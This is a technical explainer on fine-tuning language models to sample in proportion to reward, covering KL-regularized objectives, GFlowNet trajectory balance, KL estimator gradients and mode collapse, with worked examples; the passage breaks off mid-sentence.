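# Sampling in proportion to reward instead of maximizing it in language model fine-tuning

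## What does it mean to sample in proportion to reward?

Sampling in proportion to reward is an approach to fine-tuning language models that turns the scores of responses into a probability distribution and trains the model until its outputs follow that distribution. Better responses get a larger share of the probability, and those that are merely good get a smaller one. Most reinforcement learning instead pushes a model toward the responses that score highest. The main attraction of sampling in proportion to reward is more varied outputs. Models trained to maximize reward often repeat themselves, so that ten requests for a story yield much the same story, and a hundred attempts at a hard theorem may all fail in the same way.

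### Responses, rewards and training

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the product of the probabilities along the way is the probability of the complete response. For a prompt x and a response y of n tokens,

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ|x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁).

The model therefore amounts to a distribution over whole responses, and generating text means sampling from it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) starts from this view, and the rest of the subject depends on it. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, written π. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from the start of training.

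A reward r(x,y) is a score for a response. When quality is a matter of judgment, developers train a second network, called a reward model, to produce the score. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick one of four continuations of the same text, then trained a reward model to give higher scores to continuations that people were more likely to pick. When a program can check the response, developers use its result as the reward, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Such a checker might compare an answer with the known solution, run code against unit tests, or verify a proof with a proof assistant such as Lean. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls training on human preferences RLHF and training on checkers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

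Training then runs in a loop. The policy generates a batch of responses, the reward model or checker scores them, and an update raises the probability of those that score above a baseline and lowers the probability of the rest. The two standard algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), differ mainly in how they compute the baseline. PPO trains an extra network to predict it, while GRPO uses the average reward of several responses to the same prompt.

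### One best response, or a share for each

In its plain form, this loop maximizes expected reward. If one response scores higher than all others, the optimal policy produces that response every time, because any probability on another response lowers the average reward. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with perfect exploration and a flawless reward.

Maximizing reward is also a problem when several responses tie for the highest reward. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that, with a checker that returns 1 or 0, a policy that repeats a single correct answer scores exactly as well as one that spreads over all the correct answers. Infinitely many policies reach the maximum, and the varied ones score no higher than the others. The model then tends to concentrate its outputs on a few of the acceptable responses, which is usually called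 mode collapse.

In *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, for a random integer between 0 and 100, and its answers were far from uniform. Training with PPO, with the same reward for every valid number, taught the model to give valid numbers but left the distribution badly skewed, because equal rewards don't push probability from one valid number to another. They then trained the model to match the uniform distribution, and its KL divergence from uniform (defined below) fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

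Korbak and colleagues grant that translation and summarization arguably need only one good answer. They argue that a full distribution is still useful for these tasks because it carries information about how uncertain the model is, and because combining many samples often gives better results than taking the single most probable output. The case for a full distribution is stronger for fiction, or for proof search, where a rare approach may be the only one that works.

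### The target distribution

To give each response a share, one first has to say how large the shares should be. The usual choice of target distribution is

p(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies the probability that the reference model gives a response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. A high temperature β leaves the reference model almost unchanged, while at a low β, small differences in reward largely determine which responses are likely. Dividing by the normalizer Z(x), also known as the partition function, makes the probabilities sum to one. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible responses, which nobody can compute directly for real text. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) explain in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* that the unnormalized formula is enough to compare any two responses,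 because Z(x) cancels in the ratio, but it doesn't provide a way to sample one. This is why a policy needs to be trained to generate the samples.

"In proportion to reward" is therefore loose wording, which nearly always means in proportion to the reference probability times the exponentiated reward. For instance, *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes its policy as sampling responses in proportion to their rewards, but its training formula is the one above. (Its β is the inverse of the temperature, so its setting of 15 is a temperature of about 0.067.) Hu and colleagues use "reward" for a quantity that is already an unnormalized probability, so the phrase is exact in their usage.

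*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) uses the literal version, in which each outcome's target probability is its reward r divided by the sum of all rewards. The method divides each reward by how often the same outcome appears in the sampled group, which cancels the advantage that common outcomes would otherwise have. This works only when outcomes recur, because if every response in the group is different, each reward gets the same multiplier.

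Exponentiating rewards makes every response's share positive, even when its reward is negative. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, shifted their reward model's scores to have a mean of zero, so some were bound to be negative, and a negative share is meaningless. Exponentiating also removes the effect of the reward model's zero point, which is arbitrary because only differences between scores affect which response the model predicts people will pick. Adding 10 to every reward would make shares directly proportional to reward almost equal, but in the exponential target the added constant cancels against Z.

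The reference probability keeps the text readable. Ziegler and colleagues worked with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and continuations of 24 tokens, which makes about 10¹¹³ possible continuations, nearly all of them gibberish. Without π_ref, a high-scoring string of nonsense is as likely as a fluent sentence with the same score. A reward model trained only on fluent text will score some nonsense highly by accident, and even a minute fraction of 10¹¹³ strings would together be more likely than all the readable text. An entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability widely, doesn't solve this because it gives the same formula without π_ref. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the pull toward the reference model, the samples were gibberish, even with an entropy bonus in its place.

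The reference model caused the skew in the random-number task, so Hu and colleagues left that model out of the target. They could do this because the valid answers were a short list of numbers.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses. The table lists their reference probabilities and rewards, then the shares under each rule.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
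| Reference probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Reward | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Pure reward maximizer | any share | the rest | 0 | 0 |
| Literally proportional to reward | 0.323 | 0.323 | 0.290 | 0.065 |
| Target at β = 1 | 0.522 | 0.313 | 0.142 | 0.023 |
| Target at β = 0.1 | 0.585 | 0.351 | 0.065 | 0.00002 |
| Target at β = 0.01 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.00001 | almost 0 |

At β = 0.1, A has weight 0.50 · e¹⁰ ≈ 11,013, B has 0.30 · e¹⁰ ≈ 6,608, C has 0.15 · e⁹ ≈ 1,215 and D has 0.05 · e² ≈ 0.37. The weights sum to Z ≈ 18,837, and dividing each weight by Z gives its share.

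The literal rule gives D, a poor response, more than its reference share, and gives A and B equal probability although the reference model prefers A. At β = 1, the target is close to the reference model. At β = 0.1, D has almost no probability, while C still has about 6%. At β = 0.01, C has almost none either, though its reward is only 0.1 below the best. This happens because linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) state in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. The reward gap of 0.1 between A and C multiplies A's probability relative to C's by 2.7 at β = 0.1, and by about 22,000 at β = 0.01.

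The probabilities of A and B stay in a ratio of 5 to 3 in every target. Their rewards are equal, so the exponential factors cancel and only the reference probabilities remain. As β shrinks toward zero, the target approaches the reference model restricted to its top-scoring responses, where A has probability 0.625. But when β is exactly zero, the objective is pure reward maximization, and any split between A and B is optimal, including one that never produces B.

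### Two directions of error, and four groups of methods

A trained policy rarely matches its target distribution exactly, so it matters how the mismatch is measured. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q), which is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. It is zero only when p and q are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value. Reverse KL, KL(policy‖target), penalizes the policy for producing outputs that are unlikely under the target, while forward KL, KL(target‖policy), penalizes it for giving too little probability to outputs that are likely under the target.

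Reverse and forward KL rank two flawed policies differently against the target at β = 0.1. A narrow policy always writes A. A leaky policy produces A, B, C and D with shares of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, so it keeps all the good responses but also produces the bad one, D. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow policy, at 0.54 against 0.77 for the leaky one. Forward KL is only 0.12 for the leaky policy but infinite for the narrow one, because it never produces B. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses the customary labels, mode-seeking for reverse KL and mass-covering for forward KL, and attributes the lost variety of models trained on checkers to mode-seeking.

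The common practice of maximizing reward minus β times the KL divergence from the policy to the reference model has this same target as its ideal solution. Four groups of methods aim for the target more explicitly. Reward-weighted regression trains the model to imitate sampled responses, with more weight on those that score higher. Distributional policy gradient, the method of Khalifa and colleagues, lowers forward KL by weighting each sample by the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under the model that produced it. Matching by f-divergence extends that method to a family of divergences that includes both KL directions and the α-divergences between them. GFlowNet fine-tuning is named after generative flow networks, which build an object step by step and sample it with probability proportional to a reward. It typically reduces the squared difference between a response's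 log-probability under the model and its log-probability under the target, and often learns the target's normalizer during training.

### How researchers measure diversity

Entropy, the average of −log π(y|x) over the policy's own responses, is the most direct measure of diversity. In the worked example it is 1.14 for the reference model, 1.07 at β = 1, 0.86 at β = 0.1, 0.66 at β = 0.01, and zero for a policy that always writes A. Its weakness with real text is that it counts two phrasings of one idea as different responses.

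Overlap measures, which count shared words and phrases across samples, have the same weakness. Embedding distance is meant to avoid it. A separate network turns each response into a vector, and the score is the average angle-based distance between pairs. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) does this with 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. Measuring wording instead of meaning can reverse a result. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the openly released Olmo 3 models through their stages of training. On story prompts, the stories from the version trained to reason became more varied in wording, with a score that rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but more alike in meaning, with an embedding distance that fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

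Some of the variety in an untrained model's outputs is worthless because it consists of different mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also measured diversity among correct outputs only. By this measure, 83% of the loss of diversity remained on IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions, and 38% remained on MBPP, a set of short programming problems.

A simpler measure is the number of distinct answers. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) groups functionally equivalent responses and divides the number of groups by the number of samples.

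For tasks with a checker, the usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) estimates it by drawing n answers (200 in the paper), counting the c correct ones, and computing 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. At k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy. At large k it measures coverage, the share of problems that the model can solve at all, which is how *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses it. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a pass@1 of 0.01 and a pass@256 of about 0.92 on that problem. If training reduces the chance of that solution to zero, pass@1 falls by only 0.01, but pass@256 falls from about 0.92 to 0. Pass@k doesn't measure variety among correct answers, so a model that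 gives the same correct proof every time still scores 1.

Finally, researchers can ask another language model to judge how varied a set of responses is, though *Diverse Preference Learning* reports that such judges often rate poor text as less diverse. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared judge scores with embedding and word-overlap measures over several thousand sets of ten responses. The three agreed well on which method gave more novel or more varied output, but much less well on individual outputs. Word overlap was also close to its maximum by the middle of the judge's five-point scale, so it separates repetitive sets from moderately varied ones but does little to separate moderately varied sets from highly varied ones.

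## Does KL-regularized reward maximization already do this?

In theory, KL-regularized reward maximization already does this. Training on human preferences usually subtracts a KL penalty from the reward, and the policy that maximizes this penalized reward is exactly the target distribution. The match is less reliable in practice because much current training of reasoning models drops the penalty, and common implementations of the penalty push the policy toward a different distribution.

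### Why the two objectives share a solution

Take a single prompt, write p for the target, and let E stand for an average over the policy's own responses. The objective is

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

The derivation starts from the reverse KL between policy and target:

KL(π‖p) = E[log π(y) − log p(y)].

By definition, log p(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z. Substituting this gives

KL(π‖p) = E[log π(y) − log π_ref(y)] − E[r(y)]/β + log Z.

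The first term on the right is KL(π‖π_ref). Multiplying everything by β and rearranging gives

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖p).

Z depends on the reference model, the reward and β, but not on the policy, so training can change only KL(π‖p). This divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals the target p, so p is the only policy that reaches the maximum of J, which is β · log Z.

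The example with four responses confirms this. At β = 0.1, β · log Z is 0.984.

| Policy | Expected reward | β · KL to reference | Objective J | β · KL to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.000 | 0.069 | 0.931 | 0.054 |
| A and B, 5 to 3 | 1.000 | 0.022 | 0.978 | 0.007 |
| Leaky (0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.910 | 0.003 | 0.907 | 0.077 |
| Target | 0.994 | 0.009 | 0.984 | 0 |

In every row, the last two columns add up to 0.984, apart from rounding. The target gets slightly less reward than the policy that always writes A, but its penalty is much smaller. The first two policies get the same reward but have different penalties.

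Ziegler and colleagues mentioned this optimum in 2019 without deriving it. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, proved it using reverse KL. Dymetman adds that the identity also holds for any restricted set of policies, so if a network can't represent the target exactly, maximizing J still selects the policy with the lowest reverse KL among those it can represent. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, point out that the solution follows from the objective, whether PPO, GRPO or another algorithm does the optimizing.

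### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues interpret the same formula as Bayesian inference, the rule for updating a belief on evidence. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and the target is the posterior. Their appendix makes this literal by supposing that each text has some probability of being acceptable and letting the reward be the logarithm of that probability. At β = 1, the target is then the reference model conditioned on the text being acceptable, and Z is the probability that a sample from the reference model is acceptable. J(π) is a lower bound on log Z, with a gap of exactly KL(π‖p). Raising such a bound is a standard technique called variational inference.

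The Bayesian interpretation fits less well at other temperatures. Since exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, a temperature of 0.1 amounts to counting the same piece of evidence ten times. Korbak and colleagues absorb β into the reward, which is mathematically fine but doesn't help with choosing β. They concede that the Bayesian view so far gives little guidance on such settings.

The view does separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it. For example, a developer who wants to stop a model from cursing can define the target as the reference model's distribution with every text that contains a curse removed. The developer can then train the model to approximate that target, or leave the model unchanged and discard any samples that contain curses. If the results are bad, either the target was wrong or the approximation was poor, and each problem needs a different fix.

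Korbak and colleagues object to maximizing reward without the KL penalty because doing so treats the model as a way to pick the best action, when it is a distribution over texts. They cite losses of fluency and variety after reward training in translation, summarization, story generation, dialogue and code generation. They also observe that reinforcement learning degenerates without the KL term, while distributional policy gradient works well even though it minimizes forward KL instead of maximizing reward. They conclude that KL-regularized training succeeds because it matches the model to a target distribution.

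Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues claim that distributional policy gradient is not reward maximization, although its update looks like an ordinary policy gradient with P(y)/π(y) in place of the reward, where P is the unnormalized target. The average of P(y)/π(y) over the policy's samples is Z, the normalizing constant of P, for every policy, so there is nothing to maximize. They attribute the difference from KL-regularized reward maximization to an extra gradient term that appears whenever a reward depends on the policy. This term averages to zero for the KL penalty but not for P(y)/π(y).

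The other observation has held up less well, because training without a KL penalty does not usually degenerate into nonsense when a program checks the answers. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) lists several works that report better results with no KL penalty. In its experiments on mathematics problems, with models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, training on the task reward alone was stable and raised accuracy. The objection to the optimum still stands because it is mathematical, and the concern about lost variety also remains.

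### Trajectory balance gives the same average update

GFlowNet fine-tuning starts from a loss that looks nothing like J. For each sampled response, trajectory balance computes the gap

δ(y) = log π(y) + log Ẑ − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β,

where Ẑ is the current estimate of the normalizer, and squares it. Training then follows the gradient, written ∇, which is the direction in which a change to the model's parameters raises a quantity fastest. With the samples held fixed, the gradient of δ² is 2 · δ(y) · ∇log π(y).

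When the samples come from the current policy, log Ẑ has no effect on the average of this gradient. It multiplies E[∇log π(y)], and

E[∇log π(y)] = Σ π(y) · ∇π(y)/π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always sum to one, so the total can't change. Dropping that term leaves

E[∇δ²] = 2 · E[(log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β) · ∇log π(y)] = 2 · ∇KL(π‖p) = −(2/β) · ∇J(π).

The second equality uses the same fact twice, once for the constant log Z inside log p and once for the extra term from differentiating log π. Lowering the trajectory balance loss on the policy's own samples therefore moves the model, on average, in the same direction as raising the penalized reward. *Trajectory balance* (2022) introduced the loss and noted this match up to a constant, and *GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) proved a general version.

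The estimate Ẑ still affects how noisy the updates are. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so in the example at β = 0.1 the gaps for A, B, C and D are −10, −10, −9 and −2 if log Ẑ is zero. Each update then raises the probability of the sampled response, even if it is D, the bad one. These increases cancel correctly only over many samples. If log Ẑ is 9.45, the average of r/β, the gaps become −0.55, −0.55, 0.45 and 7.45. Sampling A or B now raises its probability, and sampling C or D lowers it. The average update is the same, but it takes fewer samples to estimate.

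So log Ẑ serves as a baseline, like the ones in PPO and GRPO. Whitammer and colleagues show that learning log Ẑ by gradient descent is the same as keeping a running average of the penalized reward divided by β. With on-policy samples, the learned value therefore settles near log Z − KL(π‖p), and reaches the true log Z only when the policy matches the target.

One can also recompute the baseline for each batch. *f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026) describes a common variant that estimates log Ẑ as an average over several responses to the same prompt. Multiplying the resulting gap by −β gives the response's penalized reward minus the group's average. GRPO would compute the same quantity, before it divides by the standard deviation, if the penalty were part of the reward.

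*Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) uses the equivalence in the other direction. It treats GFlowNet training as reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus and trains the sampler with PPO.

### What can still differ

Papers on GFlowNet fine-tuning often present it as an alternative to maximizing reward. *GFlowRL* (2026), for example, contrasts its objective, which aims at a distribution anchored to the reference model, with "reward-maximizing methods such as GRPO". The objectives do differ if GRPO runs without a KL penalty. If both methods use the same positive β, the contrast is mostly in terminology, and any real difference must come from the target, the divergence, the source of the samples or how the gradient is estimated.

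The target is the easiest of these to overlook. Two methods with different values of β have different targets, and one may be far more peaked than the other. FlowRL's temperature of about 0.067, for instance, is more than ten times the penalty coefficients of 0.005 or less that some GRPO runs use. The reference model can differ too. Fawkes and Hartford note that Kimi K1.5 and K2 were trained with a version of the squared loss that uses the policy that generated the batch as its reference. If every round reached its target exactly, n rounds would multiply the original probabilities by exp(n · r/β), as though the temperature were β/n. A KL penalty with a fixed reward also cannot produce some targets. Distributional policy gradient, for example, can require that half of all generated texts mention women, and a score for a single text cannot express this property of the whole distribution.

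KL-regularized training and on-policy trajectory balance both minimize reverse KL, so they should make the same kinds of error in approximating the target distribution, while a method that minimizes forward KL makes different ones.

Trajectory balance differs more clearly from ordinary policy gradients in where its samples can come from. Its squared gap is zero for every response only when the policy equals the target. This holds for responses from any source, provided, as Fawkes and Hartford state, that they cover everything the target allows. A policy gradient computed on old samples needs correction weights, which can be very noisy for long responses. Whitammer and colleagues found that the advantage of GFlowNets lay in learning from exploratory samples, especially when the target had many modes. With off-policy samples, however, the average of ∇log π(y) is generally not zero, so an error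 in Ẑ no longer cancels and can push the policy the wrong way.

Finally, two estimates of the same gradient can differ in variance. *Trajectory balance* shows that its estimate has lower variance than the plain policy-gradient estimate near the optimum. When the policy matches the target and the normalizer is correct, every gap is zero, so every sampled gradient is zero too. A good baseline gives penalized reward maximization much the same benefit.

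### Training without the penalty

All of this requires a positive β. At β = 0 the exponent r/β is undefined, so the policy has no target distribution to match. Mittal and colleagues describe setting β to zero as common when training on tasks with checkable answers. They find the KL penalty more often where the reward is a learned model that the policy might exploit, although some large reasoning projects keep it too. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists zero as the default for GRPO in TRL, a widely used open-source training library. Sometimes the penalty is removed just to save memory. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics questions, reports removing it because the policy and the reference model did not fit together on the project's two H100 processors.

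Many policies are then optimal, and the starting point, the algorithm and chance determine which one training approaches. Some variety may remain because a run starts from the reference model and stops after a limited number of steps, but the objective does not favor keeping it.

*ReToolSQL* (2026) compares training with and without a KL penalty on turning questions into database queries. One run of the Gemma 4 E4B model kept the penalty coefficient β at 0, and the other set it to 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and 0 after that. Entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10 without the penalty and to 0.20 with it, and accuracy was about 2% better with the penalty. Without it, accuracy stalled once entropy had collapsed, within 40 steps. This is only one pair of runs, and the better run also ended with β = 0, which leaves no target distribution. The result therefore suggests that a temporary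 penalty slows the loss of variety, but it is little evidence about matching a distribution.

Other results favor a weak penalty or none. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and got higher accuracy with lower β. But when they trained on samples from much older copies of the policy, runs without a penalty became unstable, and a suitable penalty stabilized them. The accuracy figures are averages over single answers, so they would barely reflect a loss of coverage.

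A GFlowNet method with a positive β therefore differs from GRPO with β = 0 in its target as well as its loss. If the GFlowNet model produces more varied outputs, the penalty alone may explain the difference. Running GRPO with the same β and a correct penalty would test that.

### Penalties with the wrong gradient

A correct penalty is harder to code than it looks. Nobody can sum over all responses to compute KL(π‖π_ref), so training software estimates it from samples. With ρ = π(y)/π_ref(y), the usual estimates are

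K1 = log ρ,  K2 = ½ (log ρ)²,  K3 = log ρ + 1/ρ − 1.

K1 and K3 give the right value on average, and K3 is usually less noisy. K2 is biased. But training uses the gradient of the penalty, and an estimate's gradient can be wrong on average even when its value is right on average. The result also depends on whether the programmer subtracts the estimate from the reward, as PPO for human preferences does, or adds it to the loss and differentiates it, as GRPO does. The table combines the analysis in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) with the training runs of Shah and colleagues, all on fresh samples.

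| Estimate and place | Average gradient | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | correct | stable |
| K1 in the loss | zero | often unstable |
| K2 in the loss | correct | not tested |
| K3 in the reward | wrong | partial or full collapse |
| K3 in the loss (GRPO) | that of KL(π_ref‖π) | stable |

When K1 is in the loss, its gradient is ∇log π(y), which averages to zero, so the penalty adds only noise, whatever the value of β. The log Ẑ term drops out of trajectory balance for the same reason. K2 is half the square of a log-ratio, like trajectory balance without a reward, and its gradient is correct for the same reason as trajectory balance's.

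K3 in the loss keeps the policy near the reference model, but through the opposite divergence, KL(π_ref‖π). Tang and Munos show that the optimum is then β · π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)), where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the four-response example at β = 0.1, this gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.571, 0.343, 0.080 and 0.006, compared with 0.585, 0.351, 0.065 and 0.00002 under the exponential target. The poor response D is nearly 300 times as likely under the GRPO-style penalty. Probability falls much more slowly as the reward drops, which keeps more of both the good alternatives and the bad ones.

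The formula treats a response as a single choice, but implementations usually apply the penalty token by token. Tang and Munos show that the gradient of the token-level K3 penalty is not the gradient of any divergence between distributions over whole responses. So even in theory, GRPO with a positive β doesn't quite do the reward maximization that the equivalence proof assumes.

The error appears to reduce accuracy. Shah and colleagues found that, at β = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss for both of their models. The average relative gain for Qwen2.5-7B was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training data. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions. They didn't test whether the correct gradient also leaves the outputs more varied.

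Some developers have started to correct the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps K3 but multiplies it by the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the older policy that generated the token, which makes the gradient unbiased. The original version's gradient has the largest errors on tokens that are much less likely under the current policy than under the reference model, because 1/ρ is then very large. The DeepSeek team also found that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, which correspond to different temperatures in distribution matching.

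## When does the target itself contain varied outputs?

A policy that matches its target perfectly is only as varied as the target. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues examine the policy that ideal training would produce. They argue that common settings produce a target with nearly all its probability on one kind of response. Mode collapse is then the correct solution, so more computing power or a better optimizer would not prevent it.

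### The odds between two responses

Since Z cancels in the ratio of two target probabilities, the log of that ratio is

log[p(y₁)/p(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

The log odds of two responses under the target are their log odds under the reference model plus their reward difference divided by β. Their reference probabilities, their rewards and β are therefore enough to predict, before any training, whether the trained model should still produce both.

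Suppose the reference model finds two responses equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the target's odds in favor of the higher-reward response are e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³ to 1, so nobody would ever see the other one. The odds would stay within 10 to 1 only if the rewards were within 0.0023 of each other.

If the rewards are equal, the last term disappears and the target keeps the reference odds at every β, as with A and B in the worked example. Weakening the KL penalty therefore doesn't make the rarer of two correct answers more likely relative to the other. The same is true of groups of responses. If a checker accepts every proof by induction and every proof by contradiction, the target keeps the ratio between their total reference probabilities. For training on checkers, the problem is milder than the paper's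 title suggests, because the target neither adds nor removes variety among correct answers and is lopsided only where the reference model already was.

When one response is better and the other is more likely under the reference model, a single value of β makes them equally likely under the target:

β = (r(y₂) − r(y₁)) / (log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)).

In the paper's example, the rewards are 0.75 and 1.0 and the log-probabilities are −4.05 and −5.95, so the two responses balance at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. The authors checked this by training a small policy over 100 possible tokens. It preferred the more likely response at β = 0.15 and the one with the higher reward at β = 0.10. But a β that balances one pair will generally not balance another, and some pairs don't balance at any β. In the earlier four-response example, C has both a lower reward and a lower reference probability than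 A, so A is more probable at every β.

Adding an entropy bonus with weight η changes the target to one proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp(r(y)/(β+η)). This narrows the gap in probability between equally good responses. When η equals β, odds of 15 to 1 shrink to about 4 to 1. However, the bonus also flattens the reference probabilities of bad responses and raises the temperature, so low rewards reduce the probability of bad responses less. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty does not change the odds between responses with equal rewards.

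### A test with two correct answers

GX-Chen and colleagues asked the language model Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and write its choice in a fixed format. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right, and anything else earned 0. They repeated ordinary KL-regularized training with several random seeds and values of β. In most runs the model learned to earn the reward, but in all except one it ended up giving the same answer every time. That answer was usually 1, which the original model already preferred.

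The target alone can't explain this result, and a full explanation also has to cover how the odds of each answer change during training. The two answers have equal rewards, so the target keeps the original model's mix of them. A run that ends up answering only 2 has moved away from its target. So has a run that ends up answering only 1, unless the original model almost never answered 2. The penalty for moving away is tiny. If the original model split its valid answers evenly, always answering 1 would incur a penalty of β · log 2, which is 0.0007 at β = 0.001, compared with a reward of 1 for a valid answer.

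### Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation

The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the target by changing the reward. The developer picks a threshold τ above which a response counts as good. In each batch, the good response with the highest reference probability becomes the anchor, z. Responses below the threshold keep their reward, and each good response gets

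r̄(y) = r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

The added term compensates a good response for being rare under the reference model. Putting r̄ into the target formula shows that the compensation is exact:

π_ref(y) · exp(r̄(y)/β) = π_ref(z) · exp(r(z)/β).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on y, so every good response has the same probability. The table applies this to the four-response example at β = 0.1.

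| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary target | 0.585 | 0.351 | 0.065 | 0.00002 |
| MARA, τ = 1.0 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.052 | 0.00002 |
| MARA, τ = 0.9 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.00001 |

Moving the threshold from 1.0 to 0.9 raises C's share from 5% to a third, because MARA ignores reward differences among responses that pass.

The changes to the reward are small. At β = 0.001, C's bonus for being rarer than A would be only 0.0012. This can still matter because it cancels part of an equally small KL penalty. After subtracting the penalty, a good response's reward is r(z) + β · log π_ref(z) − β · log π(y). Only the last term differs between good responses in the same batch, so those that are less likely under the current policy get more reward. MARA thus works like an entropy bonus that applies only to good responses. In the 1-or-2 task, many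 MARA runs reached a nearly even split and still learned the format.

MARA's formula removes the reference model's protection against nonsense that scores above the threshold τ. If a reward model mistakenly scores a garbled string above τ, that string gets the same target probability as the anchor. An accurate checker largely avoids this problem, but a learned reward model is more prone to it.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA with a learned reward model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and set the threshold at an upper percentile of each batch's rewards. They then sampled ten responses to each question in a separate test set and scored them with a second reward model. One baseline was RLOO, a method related to GRPO that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group.

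| Method | Training reward | Test reward | Variety of phrases | Distance in meaning | Distinct answers in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

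MARA does best on test reward, variety of phrases and number of distinct answers. On distance in meaning, however, its reverse-KL version scores lowest, its forward-KL version only ties with GRPO, and every trained model scores below the untrained one. The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so the reverse-KL version's lead of 0.18 over GRPO could easily be chance. The forward-KL version's lead of 0.66 is more convincing.

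MARA's gains on molecule design are modest. The authors added it to REINVENT, a standard reinforcement learning method for models that write molecules as strings of text, and allowed 10,000 reward evaluations per run. In their main comparison, over two tasks and two quality thresholds, MARA found between 4% and 12% more unique high-reward molecules than REINVENT alone. They also tried two larger values of REINVENT's reward weight, and at the smaller of these MARA found fewer molecules in three of four comparisons. MARA's molecules were also no more structurally diverse. On the task where the models found the most molecules, MARA covered 59 structurally distinct clusters and REINVENT covered 67.

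### Why expected reward drives outcomes apart

Sinha and colleagues look for the cause of collapse in the course of training. They simplify the problem to a policy that chooses directly among outcomes, where an outcome is whatever the reward depends on, such as a final answer. The policy has one adjustable score per outcome and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, the function that language models use to choose tokens. If training follows the exact gradient of expected reward, the odds between outcomes i and j change at the rate

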